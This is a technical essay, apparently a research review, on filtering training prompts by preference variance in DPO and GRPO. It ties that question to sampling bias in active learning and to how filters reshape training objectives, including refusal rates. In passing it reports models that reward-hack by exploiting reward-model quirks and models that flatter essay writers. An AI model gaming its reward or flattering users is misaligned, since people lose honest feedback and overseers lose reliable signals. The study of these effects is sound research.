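Even for a settled prompt such as "Are you an AI assistant?", a reward model will rarely give five truthful replies exactly the same score. One reply becomes the winner and another the loser, and the model learns to prefer one phrasing over another. If these score differences are random, the updates from many prompts will mostly cancel. But if the reward model gives slightly higher scores to longer replies, or to ones that open with a compliment, the updates will add up.

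Group-based reinforcement learning has the same problem when it divides by the standard deviation. Suppose four of eight responses score 0.50 and four score 0.51. Subtracting the mean gives advantages of ±0.005. Dividing by the standard deviation, also 0.005, turns them into ±1, as if the scores had been 0 and 1. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) calls this an "illusory advantage" and blames it for reward hacking in image generators, which learn to exploit the reward model's quirks instead of making better images. The problem is absent only when all the rewards in a group are exactly equal, which is common with pass-or-fail rewards but rare with a reward model's decimal scores.

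A reasonable case for filtering out prompts with small differences is that they may teach too much, and the wrong things, which is nearly the reverse of the original argument. In *Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization* (2025), an image model generated four images per prompt, giving six possible pairs. Training on the pair with the smallest score gap degraded performance, while training on all six gave intermediate results. For language models, *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) likewise found that DPO did poorly on pairs with narrow gaps, though none of the pairings left a model worse than before DPO.

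*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) documents more serious harm, in a behaviour that counts as a value. DPO meant to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe requests instead lowered its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. The drop was caused by training on pairs whose two responses had very similar representations inside the model, which moved probability away from both responses and towards harmful answers. Filtering out such pairs largely prevented the drop. The filter uses similarity of representation rather than of score, but two slightly different refusals would often be similar in both. For a developer who uses winner-takes-all labels, this result is a better reason to drop settled prompts than any of the theorems.

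### Gradient size and learning

Even if settled prompts do produce small gradients, it doesn't follow that contested prompts teach much, because all these theorems give only upper limits on gradient size. A story-writing prompt may have high preference variance because the judge's scores vary for reasons that don't recur on other prompts, and its updates may then add up to very little. The total change depends on the direction of the updates as well as their size. A hundred updates of length 1 in the same direction move the parameters by 100 units, while a hundred updates of length 5 in unrelated directions move them by about 50.

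Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, tested whether tasks with larger gradients improve more. They trained language models by reinforcement learning on mixtures of tasks. In one mixture, basic arithmetic had squared gradients up to 33 times as large as those of harder mathematics, but it improved least in the second half of training. In another, programming had the largest gradients but one of the smallest gains. The researchers then sampled tasks in proportion to their gradients. Average accuracy fell in five of six comparisons, with the largest drop from 69.7% to 66.0%.

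Within a single task, gradients and gains did tend to rise and fall together. Wu and colleagues explain the contrast with a standard result from optimization. For a well-behaved loss $f$ with minimum $f^*$,

$$2\mu \le \frac{\|\nabla f\|^2}{f - f^*} \le 2M,$$

where $\mu$ and $M$ describe how steep and how curved the loss is. Within one task these constants are fixed, so a large squared gradient goes with a large remaining error. Another task has other constants, and comparing gradients between tasks is then like comparing prices in different currencies. Preference data mix identity questions, essay reviews, requests for malware and recipes, which look more like separate tasks than like variants of one. If that is right, gradient size is a poor guide to which of them a model still needs to learn.

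A model can also learn slowly from prompts that regularly contribute to training. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) counted how often each prompt contributed when the model produced eight responses at a time and groups with identical rewards were excluded. Prompts on which the model improved slowly contributed on an average of 2.14 steps per run, compared with 3.13 for learnable prompts, so lack of variance was part of the problem. But 35 of the 156 slow prompts contributed at least as often as the average learnable prompt, and the model still made little progress on them.

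The best evidence on the other side comes from image generation. In *SPROUT*, Hu, Mehra and Mussmann (2026) trained a text-to-image model with a method that compares 24 images per prompt. They favoured prompts whose text predicted a large gradient. The model reached the best score of random selection in 2.27 times fewer training steps. Favouring prompts with high predicted reward variance gave a factor of 1.80, a difference within the noise of three runs. In a fairly uniform domain, then, both quantities are useful for choosing prompts.

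Two details of that study are evidence against a strict filter, however. The selection rule gave even the least promising prompts some chance of being chosen. When Hu and colleagues took only the prompts with the highest predicted variance, most of the gain disappeared, and in one configuration a run collapsed completely. The benefits were also uneven. Accuracy on prompts that ask for two objects was 0.58, compared with 0.51 under random selection, but accuracy on prompts that ask for a particular number of objects was 0.34, compared with 0.39 under random selection and 0.37 for the untrained model. Three runs are too few to be confident about the drop in counting accuracy, which the overall score did not show.

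### The experiments of Guo and colleagues

Guo and colleagues tested their filter on two chat models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. They estimated preference variance with an 8-billion-parameter reward model and ran DPO separately on the highest-variance half of the prompts, a random half, and the lowest-variance half. The main test was AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's responses to 805 general requests with reference responses. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each model won, corrected for the judge's bias toward long responses.

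| Model and prompts | Highest half | Random half | Lowest half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, UltraFeedback | 36.2 | 34.9 | 34.8 |
| Llama, Chatbot Arena | 36.2 | 33.6 | 32.9 |
| Mistral, UltraFeedback | 31.2 | 31.0 | 30.1 |
| Mistral, Chatbot Arena | 32.5 | 29.1 | 28.2 |

The highest half came first in every comparison, but mostly by small margins. Guo and colleagues put the standard error of their scores at 1 to 2 points. If the errors are independent, the standard error of a difference between two scores is about 1.4 to 2.8 points, so the 1.4-point gap between the highest and lowest halves in the first row could easily be chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the highest half coming first every time, including when Guo and colleagues repeated all four comparisons with a weaker penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Over the eight comparisons, the highest half beat the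 random half by an average of 1.7 points.

The random half, by contrast, beat the lowest half by an average of only 0.2 points, and in two of the eight comparisons the lowest half did better. Before DPO, the Llama model scored 24.8. Training on the lowest half of UltraFeedback raised its score to 34.8, a gain nearly 90% as large as the one from the highest half. The model evidently learned a great deal from low-variance prompts about writing responses that GPT-4 Turbo rates highly, as one would expect if winner-takes-all labels produce full-sized updates. But many prompts in the lowest half were probably far from settled, so the experiment can't show how much the model would have learned from the most uniform tenth.

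Guo and colleagues support the link between variance and gradients with curves of training loss rather than measurements of the gradient. The loss fell fastest, and the margin between chosen and rejected responses grew fastest, on the half of prompts with the highest variance. Larger gradients would produce that pattern, but so would more consistent ones. Consistency may well be the better explanation, because every pair starts with the same loss and the same factor of ½ in its gradient, and clear differences in quality probably resemble one another from prompt to prompt in a way that trivial ones don't.

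The comparison mentioned earlier, between the top tenth of UltraFeedback and the whole dataset, used the dataset's own labels. Guo and colleagues call these human annotations, although GPT-4 produced them. Without length correction, the top tenth gave a win rate of 37.0% and the whole dataset gave 36.4%. With the correction, the figures were 34.3% and 32.5%. Both gaps are within or close to the margin of error, so the safest reading is that a well-chosen tenth did about as well as the whole dataset. That would greatly reduce the data needed for training. But Guo and colleagues report no run on a random tenth, and DPO on this dataset may need few examples regardless of how they are chosen. The model trained on the whole dataset peaked less than two thirds of the way through training. Other studies of prompt selection have reached conflicting results.

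None of these tests measures safety or values. A model could start denying that it is an AI without losing a point on AlpacaEval or Arena-Hard, the other benchmark, unless a request raised the matter. One of the training sets, HH-RLHF, contains comparisons about harmlessness. With the largest reward model, the models trained on the highest- and lowest-variance halves of that set scored 35.1 and 35.0 after the length correction, but Guo and colleagues didn't report whether the two models differed in how often they refused harmful requests. The closest the study comes to measuring a value is one chosen example of a difference in candour, which is weak evidence. When asked why turkeys became the official food of Thanksgiving, the model trained on high-variance prompts pointed out that they aren't, while the model trained on low-variance prompts accepted the premise.

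### Does dropping them cost nothing?

Even if a model learns nothing from a prompt under one method, the prompt may still contain something important to learn. Razin and colleagues presented their 2023 theorem as a warning about this, not as a reason to discard data. In three of the seven text-generation datasets they examined, the starting model's responses to many prompts were uniformly poor, and reinforcement learning hardly improved them. On one of these datasets, which consists of questions about stories, reinforcement learning alone reached a reward of 0.10, compared with 0.54 when supervised fine-tuning came first. Raising the learning rate or making sampling more random didn't help. The Adam optimizer didn't help either, because it rescales the update for a whole batch of prompts but leaves these prompts' share of it as small as before.

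Razin and colleagues also built small classification tasks in which they could compute the exact gradient over every possible answer. Reinforcement learning still stalled on the low-variance inputs, so bad luck in sampling was not the only cause, while supervised fine-tuning learned them quickly. On the story dataset, fine-tuning on worked examples for 1% of the prompts, for 40% of the usual number of steps, was enough for reinforcement learning to reach 96% of the reward it reached after full fine-tuning. Similarly, a model that flatters the writer of every poor essay has much to learn about candour, and a few written examples could probably get it started, but a variance filter would drop the prompt as uninformative.

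Prompts that the model already answers well can also matter because they keep it close to the reference model. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes a training run on 190 mathematics problems for which 512 attempts by a small model had either all succeeded or all failed. The advantages vanished, as the theory predicts, and the penalty for straying from the reference model dominated the updates. Training on these problems added no new skill.

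DPO can have a similar effect, as the gradient formula that includes the judge shows. Suppose the judge is indifferent between two responses, so $p_J$ is ½, and the developer keeps the pair and labels it each way half the time. At the start $p_\theta$ is also ½, so the gradient is zero. If training on other prompts then moves $p_\theta$ to 0.8, $p_J - p_\theta$ becomes −0.3, and training on the pair pushes the model back toward ½. A filter that measures variance only once, before training, can't detect this, because the gradient appears only after the model has begun to drift.

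## Sampling bias in active learning

The arguments about gradients cover one prompt at a time, but a filter skews the whole mixture of prompts. Researchers encountered this problem long before preference training, in *active learning*, where the training algorithm chooses which examples to have labelled. In ordinary supervised training, which *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) calls *passive learning*, the labelled examples are a random sample.

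Active learning appeals to developers who have plenty of raw data but must pay for labels. In *Two faces of active learning*, Dasgupta describes a best case in which points lie on a line and their labels change from − to + at an unknown threshold. If passive learning needs a million labels to find the threshold to a given accuracy, an algorithm that always queries the midpoint of the remaining interval needs about 20.

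The most common method is *uncertainty sampling*:

1. Label a few examples at random.
2. Fit a classifier to all the labels so far.
3. Get the label of the example about which the classifier is least certain, usually the one nearest its boundary between − and +.
4. Return to step 2.

A variance filter's preference for contested prompts is similar in spirit.

### Points on a line

Dasgupta and Hsu (2008), in *Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning*, were among the first to show clearly that this procedure can fail permanently. Their data lie in four groups on a line. A classifier is a single boundary that labels everything on its left − and everything on its right +. No boundary labels every point correctly. The table compares a boundary $w$ in the middle of the centre group with a boundary $w^*$ between the two groups on the left.

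| Group, from left to right | Share of points | Correct label | Errors with $w$ | Errors with $w^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far left | 45% | − | 0 | 0 |
| Inner left | 5% | + | 5% | 0 |
| Centre | 5% | − in its left half, + in its right half | 0 | 2.5% |
| Far right | 45% | + | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100% | | 5% | 2.5% |

Nine tenths of the points are in the outer groups, so a small starting sample often contains nothing else. Ten random points miss the inner-left group 60% of the time. The first boundary then falls in the centre group. The algorithm queries the unlabelled points closest to the boundary, which are also in the centre group, and their labels move the boundary towards $w$. All later queries come from the same group. The inner-left points are far enough from the boundary to count as certain, so the algorithm never queries them and continues to misclassify them all.

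More queries only locate $w$ more precisely. After a million queries, the error rate is still 5%, twice that of $w^*$. A thousand random labels would include about 50 from the inner-left group, normally enough to move the boundary to $w^*$. Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *Uncertainty Sampling is Preconditioned Stochastic Gradient Descent on Zero-One Loss*, credit the name for this failure, the *missed cluster effect*, to a 2006 paper on text classification by Schütze and colleagues. Dasgupta and Hsu expect it to be worse in data with many dimensions, where there are more regions in which a group could go unsampled.

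Some later algorithms that Dasgupta surveys avoid this problem by tracking every classifier that is still plausible given the labels so far and querying any point on which those classifiers disagree. After the same ten starting points, every boundary between the outer groups is still plausible. These boundaries label the inner-left group differently, so the algorithm queries it. Where all of them agree, the algorithm fills in the label itself, and no region drops out of the training set. *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford, 2008) instead corrects the bias with weights, which works as long as every point keeps some minimum chance of selection.

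The permanent failure is therefore a flaw of uncertainty sampling, not of active learning in general. Variance filters are more like uncertainty sampling because they rely on a single model's behaviour and do not replace the prompts they drop.

### The formal definition

Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning*, define the bias formally. Developers would like to minimize the *population risk*, the expected loss over the distribution of examples that the model will serve:

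$$R(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p_{\text{data}}}\big[\ell(y, f_\theta(x))\big].$$

Here $f_\theta(x)$ is the model's output for the input $x$, $y$ is the correct label, and $\ell$ is the loss. In practice developers can only average the loss over the $M$ examples that have labels:

$$\tilde R(\theta) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \ell(y_m, f_\theta(x_m)).$$

If the examples are a random sample, this average has the right expected value and converges to $R(\theta)$ as $M$ grows. If an algorithm has picked them, it generally does neither. The simplest case is a fixed rule that keeps each input $x$ with probability $a(x)$. The average then converges to $\mathbb{E}[a\,\ell]/\mathbb{E}[a]$, and its distance from the population risk is

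$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[a\,\ell]}{\mathbb{E}[a]} - R(\theta) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(a,\ell)}{\mathbb{E}[a]}.$$

The number of examples doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so collecting more of them can't close the gap. The gap disappears only if selection is uncorrelated with the loss. Active learning is designed to select hard examples, so $\tilde R$ usually overstates the risk.

Overstating risk is harmful when the overstatement is larger for some classifiers than for others, as in the line example. Suppose the algorithm has queried thousands of points close to $w$, evenly on both sides. On those points, $w$ makes almost no errors and $w^*$ gets half of them wrong, although $w^*$ is the better classifier over the whole population.

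Many researchers do not correct for sampling bias in active learning. Farquhar and colleagues checked the 15 most-cited papers that build on an influential method of active learning for images. Two mentioned the bias, and neither addressed it. The physicist David MacKay had noted it in 1992 but dismissed it on Bayesian grounds. Farquhar and colleagues reply that his argument assumes the model class contains the true model.

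### Selecting prompts and selecting verdicts

A biased estimate of risk can still have the same minimizer as the true risk, in which case the bias in the estimate does not bias the learned values. Whether the minimizers match depends largely on what information the selection rule uses.

Take a rule that uses the prompt alone. For some prompt, the judge prefers a refusal to a compliant response with probability $p_J$, and the model in training gives that preference a probability of $q$. If the rule keeps the prompt with probability $a$, the slope of the expected logarithmic loss with respect to $q$ is

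$$a \cdot \frac{q - p_J}{q(1-q)}.$$

The slope is zero at $q = p_J$ for any positive $a$. Liu and Li (2023), in *Understanding Uncertainty Sampling via Equivalent Loss*, use this calculation to show that selection leaves the best prediction for each input unchanged. Selection still affects how much data the model gets about each prompt, and so how quickly it learns that prediction.

That holds only if the model can treat prompts separately. Suppose a model can't distinguish requests to hack a computer from questions about firewalls, and the two are equally common. The judge prefers a refusal 95% of the time for hacking and 5% of the time for firewalls, so the best single value of $q$ is 50%. If a filter keeps hacking requests four times as often as firewall questions, the best value becomes 77%, and the model refuses firewall questions far too often. A model that can distinguish them would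 learn 95% and 5% with or without the filter.

The rule must also give every prompt some chance of selection. The prompts that have such a chance are the rule's *support*, and the training data don't constrain the model on prompts outside it. Richards, Starr and colleagues (2011), in *Active Learning to Overcome Sample Selection Bias*, found an extreme case in astronomy. They trained a classifier on 1,542 well-studied variable stars and applied it to 50,124 others, many of them unlike any star in the training set. The classifier assigned 18% of the 50,124 to a rare type with two modes of pulsation, apparently because noisy measurements resembled that type more than any other it had learned. Richards and colleagues point out that no weighting of the training data could fix this. Instead, they used active learning to label some of the unfamiliar stars, with an algorithm choosing those that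 would most improve predictions across the whole set. Agreement with an existing catalogue rose from 65.5% to 79.5%.

Statisticians call a change in the distribution of inputs *covariate shift*. It does no lasting harm when the model class contains the truth and the selected inputs cover the whole range, a result for which a 2000 paper by Hidetoshi Shimodaira is usually cited. The line example violates both conditions, because no boundary is correct everywhere and the inner-left group can never be selected.

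Selection on the label is more dangerous, since it can mislead a perfectly flexible model with unlimited data. If a rule keeps verdicts for response $y_1$ with probability $a_1$ and verdicts for $y_2$ with probability $a_2$, the share of the remaining verdicts that favour $y_1$ is

$$\frac{p_J\,a_1}{p_J\,a_1 + (1-p_J)\,a_2}.$$

Suppose the judge prefers a refusal 60% of the time, and the rule discards half of the verdicts for compliance. The judge then prefers refusal in 75% of the remaining comparisons, and a correct model will learn that rate.

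Variance filters don't favor one response this directly, because they use the size of a score gap and not its direction. They can still distort the verdicts if the judge is noisy. For example, if a judge scores one response an average of one point higher than another, and the gap is normally distributed across repeated scorings with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the better response wins about 75% of the time. If a filter keeps only scorings with a gap of at least 2 points in either direction, the better response wins 92% of those, so a moderate preference looks nearly certain.

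Where a particular variance filter falls depends on how the developer builds it:

- *Filters that predict variance from the text of the prompt* select on the prompt. So do filters that measure variance on one batch of responses and train on another, as Olmo 3's pass-rate filter does. Guo and colleagues' filter also belongs here when people supply the labels afterwards, because the inexpensive reward model that picks the prompts never sees their verdicts.
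- *Filters that require a minimum gap between the scores used for training*, such as the one for LLM-jp-4, select on the score. With a reward model that always gives the same text the same score, this amounts to selecting on the prompt and the responses, and the verdicts stay intact. With people, or with a language model whose scores vary between runs, it exaggerates preferences as in the example above.
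- *Filters that drop groups with identical rewards in group-based reinforcement learning* also use the training scores, but the dropped groups would have contributed nothing to the update. Replacing them with other groups makes the average update larger without changing its direction, apart from any penalty for straying from the reference model.

The last case is an exception to the worry about filters, but it covers only groups whose rewards are exactly equal. A filter with a higher threshold also removes prompts that would have contributed something.

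### A different loss

Uncertainty sampling has a mixed record. Its inventors, Lewis and Gale, reported in 1994 that for 6 of 10 text categories, a classifier trained on 999 selected examples did better than one trained on all 319,463. In other studies, the method did much worse than random sampling, and its performance often depended on the starting sample. Mussmann and Liang were the first to explain both results, by showing that the method in effect optimizes a different loss from the one in the code.

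Developers usually care about a classifier's error rate, but they can't minimize it directly, because it changes in jumps as individual training points switch sides. They minimize a smooth substitute such as the logistic loss, which also depends on how confidently the classifier is right or wrong. Now consider a small movement of the boundary. Only points close to it switch sides, so the slope of the population error rate depends on those points alone. Uncertainty sampling trains on the same points, and so close to the boundary the substitute loss pushes about equally hard on all of them. Mussmann and Liang prove that

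$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \ell(z,\theta)\big] = \eta\,\nabla Z_r(\theta),$$

where $z$ is an example that the algorithm selects from a band around the boundary, $r$ sets the width of the band, $Z_r$ is a smoothed version of the population error rate, and $\eta$ is a positive number. The algorithm computes gradients of the substitute loss, yet on average they point along the gradient of the error rate. The theorem assumes a substitute loss that is exactly linear near the boundary. The logistic loss isn't, but the resulting error shrinks quickly as the band narrows.

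Developers want lower error, so this bias can help. But the error rate often has several local minima, and the algorithm may settle in a poor one. On the line, both $w$ and $w^*$ are local minima. To get from 5% error at $w$ to 2.5% at $w^*$, the boundary would have to pass through a position with 7.5% error.

Mussmann and Liang ran uncertainty sampling on artificial data with four clusters, starting each run with two labelled points. Each run settled at an error rate of about 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, compared with about 20% for random sampling. They also tested 22 real datasets. On most of them, and for most starting sample sizes, uncertainty sampling had a higher average error than training on all the data. Larger starting samples lowered the average error and made the results less variable.

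Liu and Li later showed that the smoothed error rate is one case of a more general pattern. If an algorithm queries an example with probability $U$, its average update is $U\nabla\ell$, and a function with that gradient is called the *equivalent loss*. For the logistic loss and a rule that queries only within a fixed distance of the decision boundary, the equivalent loss matches the logistic loss within that distance and is flat beyond it. Confident mistakes, which the ordinary logistic loss penalizes most, therefore produce no gradient.

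For some other combinations of loss and query rule, the equivalent loss has no separate local minima, so the learned model need not depend on the starting sample. For a class of these combinations, Liu and Li prove an upper bound on the error that is no higher than the corresponding bound for passive learning with the same number of labels, provided the model class is rich enough. *On the Convergence of Loss and Uncertainty-based Active Learning Algorithms* (2023) extends the analysis to rules that query more often where the expected loss is higher. *Convergence of Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning* (2021) proves that one version of uncertainty sampling reaches the best linear classifier, but Liu and Li note that the proof requires data that a linear classifier can separate perfectly.

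### What carries over to preference training

A model that flatters the writer of almost every poor essay resembles a classifier that is confidently wrong about the inner-left group, and a variance filter misses its mistake in the same way. One random label from the inner-left group exposes the classifier's error, but a judge comparing two flattering reviews from the model can only pick the better flattery. Training without the filter would therefore teach the model little more about candour than training with it. The missed cluster effect still occurs, but mainly because the model supplies its own examples, so random prompts can't correct it without some written examples of candour.

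A filter can make the problem slightly worse if it measures variance on one batch of responses and the model trains on another, since the filter may discard a prompt just before the model happens to write a candid response. However, a developer can detect the problem from the average score, whereas the unlabelled inner-left points provide no evidence of the mistake.

Mussmann and Liang's procedure refits the classifier to all its labels each time, including those from the random starting sample. Preference training normally has no such random sample once a filter has chosen the prompts. The nearest equivalent is supervised fine-tuning, whose effects last only to the extent that later updates don't undo them. If the comparison holds, broad fine-tuning should make the result of filtered training less erratic, but these experiments with simple classifiers are only weak evidence for that.

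Dasgupta and Hsu's learner stays wrong permanently because the correct labels never change and the queried labels keep the boundary from moving. In preference training, a prompt with low response variance can later gain variance, for example if some of the essay reviews become candid as a side effect of other updates. A filter that runs at every step would then include the prompt again, so permanent exclusion is a risk mainly for one-time filters.

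A filter applied once has a clear objective, the original loss on the prompts it keeps. For filters that keep running, Liu and Li's work suggests that when a model's output is more than a single number, an equivalent loss exists only if the selection probability changes in step with the loss. A variance filter has no general reason to meet that condition, so training may not be minimizing any single loss.

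The size of modern networks weakens the argument about compromise. A large language model can easily distinguish a hacking request from a question about firewalls, so it doesn't have to refuse both at the same rate. Similarly, Farquhar and colleagues found that removing the bias clearly improved linear regression but left an image-recognition network about as good as before or slightly worse. They explain that overfitting makes a network's loss on its training data too low, while active selection makes it too high, so the two errors partly cancel.

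That network had roughly 80,000 parameters, and the selection rule gave every image some chance of being chosen. Neither condition is typical of a filtered preference run. Preference training is also short and usually penalizes departures from the reference model, so a language model may not learn every distinction it could represent. It could therefore plausibly still compromise between prompts, though probably much less than a linear model would. Extra capacity doesn't help with prompts outside the support, because a flexible network can fit the selected prompts equally well while giving many different answers to the rest. It also doesn't protect against selection on verdicts, because a network that could match the judge's true preference of 75% will match the inflated 92% just as closely.

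## How a filter changes what training aims at

Suppose the judge only passes or fails each response. Training can then raise only one number for each prompt $x$, its pass rate $p(x)$, and simple calculus gives the objective that a filtered run maximizes. The most common filter in reinforcement learning leaves the unfiltered objective unchanged, but some similar-looking filters remove nearly all the reward for making a behaviour fully reliable.

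### From weights to objectives

REINFORCE, the simplest form of reinforcement learning for language models, makes responses that pass more likely and ignores the rest. Its average update for a prompt is $\nabla p(x)$, the direction that raises the pass rate fastest, so over many prompts it maximizes the average pass rate. Now multiply each prompt's update by a weight $w(p)$ that depends on the pass rate. By the chain rule, $\nabla h(p(x)) = h'(p(x))\,\nabla p(x)$, so the weighted update maximizes

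$$J_h(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h(p(x))\big], \qquad \text{where } h'(p) = w(p).$$

Here $h(p)$ is the value of having a pass rate of $p$, and $w(p)$ is the value of a small improvement from there.

*What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) shows that several popular methods fit this pattern and differ only in $h$. For REINFORCE, $h(p) = p$, so every percentage point counts equally. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which for pass-or-fail scores is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ in a large group. The weight is therefore $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and integrating gives $h(p) = 2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$. A point gained at 99% counts five times as much as one gained at 50%. Small groups weaken this emphasis on extremes. With eight responses, the weight in Davis and Recht's formula never exceeds about 1.4 times its value at 50%.

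*Reinforce-Ada* (Xiong, Ye and colleagues, 2025) derives the same rule and notes that a developer can apply the weight either by scaling the update or by training on the prompt more often. A filter does the second. Keeping a prompt with probability $w(p)$ and then training on it normally changes the objective, much as uncertainty sampling in effect minimizes a different loss from the one in the code. Here a single objective always exists because the weight depends only on $p$, the number that training raises, though a filter that keeps running may not have one in general.

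### Tied groups

Call a group *tied* if all its responses get the same reward. The chance that $k$ responses show any difference is

$$1 - p^k - (1-p)^k.$$

For eight responses this is 0.99 at a pass rate of 50%, 0.57 at 90%, 0.077 at 99% and 0.008 at 99.9%. The formula is symmetric, so a pass rate of 1% also gives 0.077.

*DAPO* (2025) documents a system for training models in mathematical reasoning. It describes the best-known filter for tied groups, *dynamic sampling*, which works like the one in Olmo 3. The system generates sixteen responses per prompt and replaces tied groups until it has a full batch of 512 prompts. With groups of eight, such a filter would keep groups for a behaviour that the model shows 99% of the time about a thirteenth as often as groups for one it shows half the time. This difference alone does not show that the filter neglects reliable behaviours.

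For a group-based update, that conclusion is wrong. Write $g$ for the update from one group and $K$ for the share of all groups that are not tied. Tied groups have $g = 0$ with or without a filter, so

$$\mathbb{E}[\,g \mid \text{not tied}\,] = \frac{\mathbb{E}[g]}{K}.$$

Dropping tied groups and refilling the batch makes the expected update longer but leaves its direction unchanged. At a pass rate of 99%, all the learning already comes from the 7.7% of groups that contain a failure, and the average update from those groups is thirteen times the average over all groups. Because the filter keeps only a thirteenth of the groups, the expected total update per group sampled stays the same. Gholipour and colleagues warn about filters in general, but they too describe this method, dynamic sampling, as correct, though compute-intensive.

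Xiong and colleagues object that such filters discard difficult prompts, so the model never learns to solve them. But even without the filter, the model would have learned nothing from a group of eight failures. The problem is that too few answers are sampled per prompt. Their own data illustrate the effect of sample size. On one set of mathematics problems, a model got all of its answers right on 35.3% of prompts when it gave four answers to each, and on only 10.2% when it gave 256.

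*Failure Makes the Agent Stronger* (2025) similarly proves that removing responses with zero advantage leaves a group's expected gradient unchanged, and that removing those with nearly zero advantage changes it only slightly. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) shows that, for a different loss, keeping only mixed groups doesn't change the perfect solutions on any prompt with a pass rate strictly between 0 and 1.

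### What dropping ties does change

The filter first changes the size of the step. If 60% of groups are tied, dropping them makes the average update 2.5 times as large, although the Adam optimizer offsets much of the increase. Refilling the batch with informative groups also makes the update less noisy. These effects may explain why dynamic sampling helps. In *DAPO*, accuracy on a competition mathematics test rose from 42% to 50% with the addition of dynamic sampling, the last of its improvements. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) reports smaller gains on another test. Accuracy was 65.0% without a filter, 67.1% with tied groups dropped, and 68.3% with the batch also refilled, which took 1.8 times as much generation. The margins of error were about 1.5 points.

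*Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (Bae, Hong and colleagues, 2025) includes an unintended check on how much chance and step size can affect scores. Its 3-billion-parameter model averaged 26.3 over five mathematics tests without a filter, 24.9 when training dropped only the groups with no correct answers, 24.2 when it dropped only the groups with no wrong answers, and 27.3 when it dropped both. If correctness had been the only reward, all four runs would have had the same objective. The runs also rewarded format and language, so their objectives were not exactly the same, but the three-point spread suggests that chance and step size can produce differences as large as many of the gains that papers credit to filtering.

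The second change matters more for values. A tied group still contributes to the penalty for straying from the reference policy, which is usually based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two policies are. A filter that drops tied groups also drops their contribution to this penalty. In *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs*, that contribution dominated the updates in the run on all-or-nothing problems. After filtering, a prompt with a 99% pass rate keeps only 7.7% of its former penalty relative to the reward part, so the restraint on drift is weakest where the model was already behaving well.

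*DAPO* has no KL penalty for the filter to remove. The paper omits the penalty because a reasoning model's distribution can move far from its starting point anyway, and contrasts this with training on human preferences, where staying close is part of the goal. *DAPO* does penalize very long responses, however. A group of sixteen correct answers, some of them too long, would still teach the model something about length if the filter didn't drop it.

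The cancellation also fails for near-ties. Yu (2026), in *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical*, trained a small model on school mathematics with a length penalty of up to 0.3 on the reward. Wrong answers then differed slightly in reward, with the shortest scoring best, and dividing by the standard deviation magnified these differences. Without a filter, accuracy fell from about 72% to 8%, as the model learned to stop after a few words. A filter on the total reward didn't help (4%), because rewards within the failed groups no longer tied. A filter on correctness alone changed the objective for the better and kept accuracy at 75%. Without the division, the model didn't collapse with either filter or with none.

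### Filters that change the objective

The cancellation occurs only if the filter uses the same responses that produce the update. Suppose instead that a developer tests each prompt with eight responses, keeps it if they differ, and then samples new responses for training. The new responses give the prompt's normal average update, which doesn't compensate for the times the filter dropped the prompt. Training therefore weights each prompt by its chance of being kept, so a percentage point gained at 99% counts a thirteenth as much as one gained at 50%.

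Choosing prompts in proportion to their reward variance, $w(p) = p(1-p)$, goes further. Integrating $w$ gives $h(p) = p^2/2 - p^3/3$, which is nearly flat at both ends. Moving from 98% to 100% reliability raises $h$ about 25 times less than moving from 49% to 51%. If the developer also uses GRPO, its division by the standard deviation reduces this factor to about five.

The extreme case is a window filter, such as one that keeps only prompts with pass rates between 20% and 80%. Then $h$ rises across that range and is flat outside it, so the objective has the same value whether the model refuses 81% of malware requests or all of them.

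Davis and Recht note, however, that every increasing $h$ has the same ideal solution, a policy that always passes. A flexible enough model with unlimited training would therefore reach it under any of these weights except the window. They see no reason to prefer any $h$ to plain $h(p) = p$, and they admit that the practical effects are hard to guess when there are many prompts.

The weights matter when other training pushes against the reward. As a simple illustration, suppose that one number, the log-odds of refusing, controls how often a model refuses malware requests. The refusal reward raises this number at a rate proportional to $w(p)\,p(1-p)$, since the same change in log-odds moves the refusal rate less when that rate is near 0 or 1. Training on other prompts, such as harmless requests that the model should fulfil, lowers the log-odds at a constant rate, chosen so that REINFORCE without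 a filter settles at 99% refusals. The table shows the weights at four pass rates, and the refusal rate at which each rule would settle if all the rules had equal weight at a 50% pass rate. The last three rows use REINFORCE for the update.

| Rule | 50% | 90% | 99% | 99.9% | Refusals settle at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, no filter | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 99% |
| GRPO with large groups, no filter | 2.0 | 3.3 | 10 | 32 | 99.96% |
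| Keep if eight separate responses differ | 0.99 | 0.57 | 0.077 | 0.008 | 96% |
| Choose in proportion to $p(1-p)$ | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.0099 | 0.001 | 95% |
| Keep if $p$ is between 20% and 80% | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80% |

A model that refuses 95% of malware requests helps with five times as many as one that refuses 99%. The exact figures depend on an invented opposing force, but the ordering would hold for other forces too, because a rule with little weight near 100% can't counter even a weak one.

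### Filters built for mathematics

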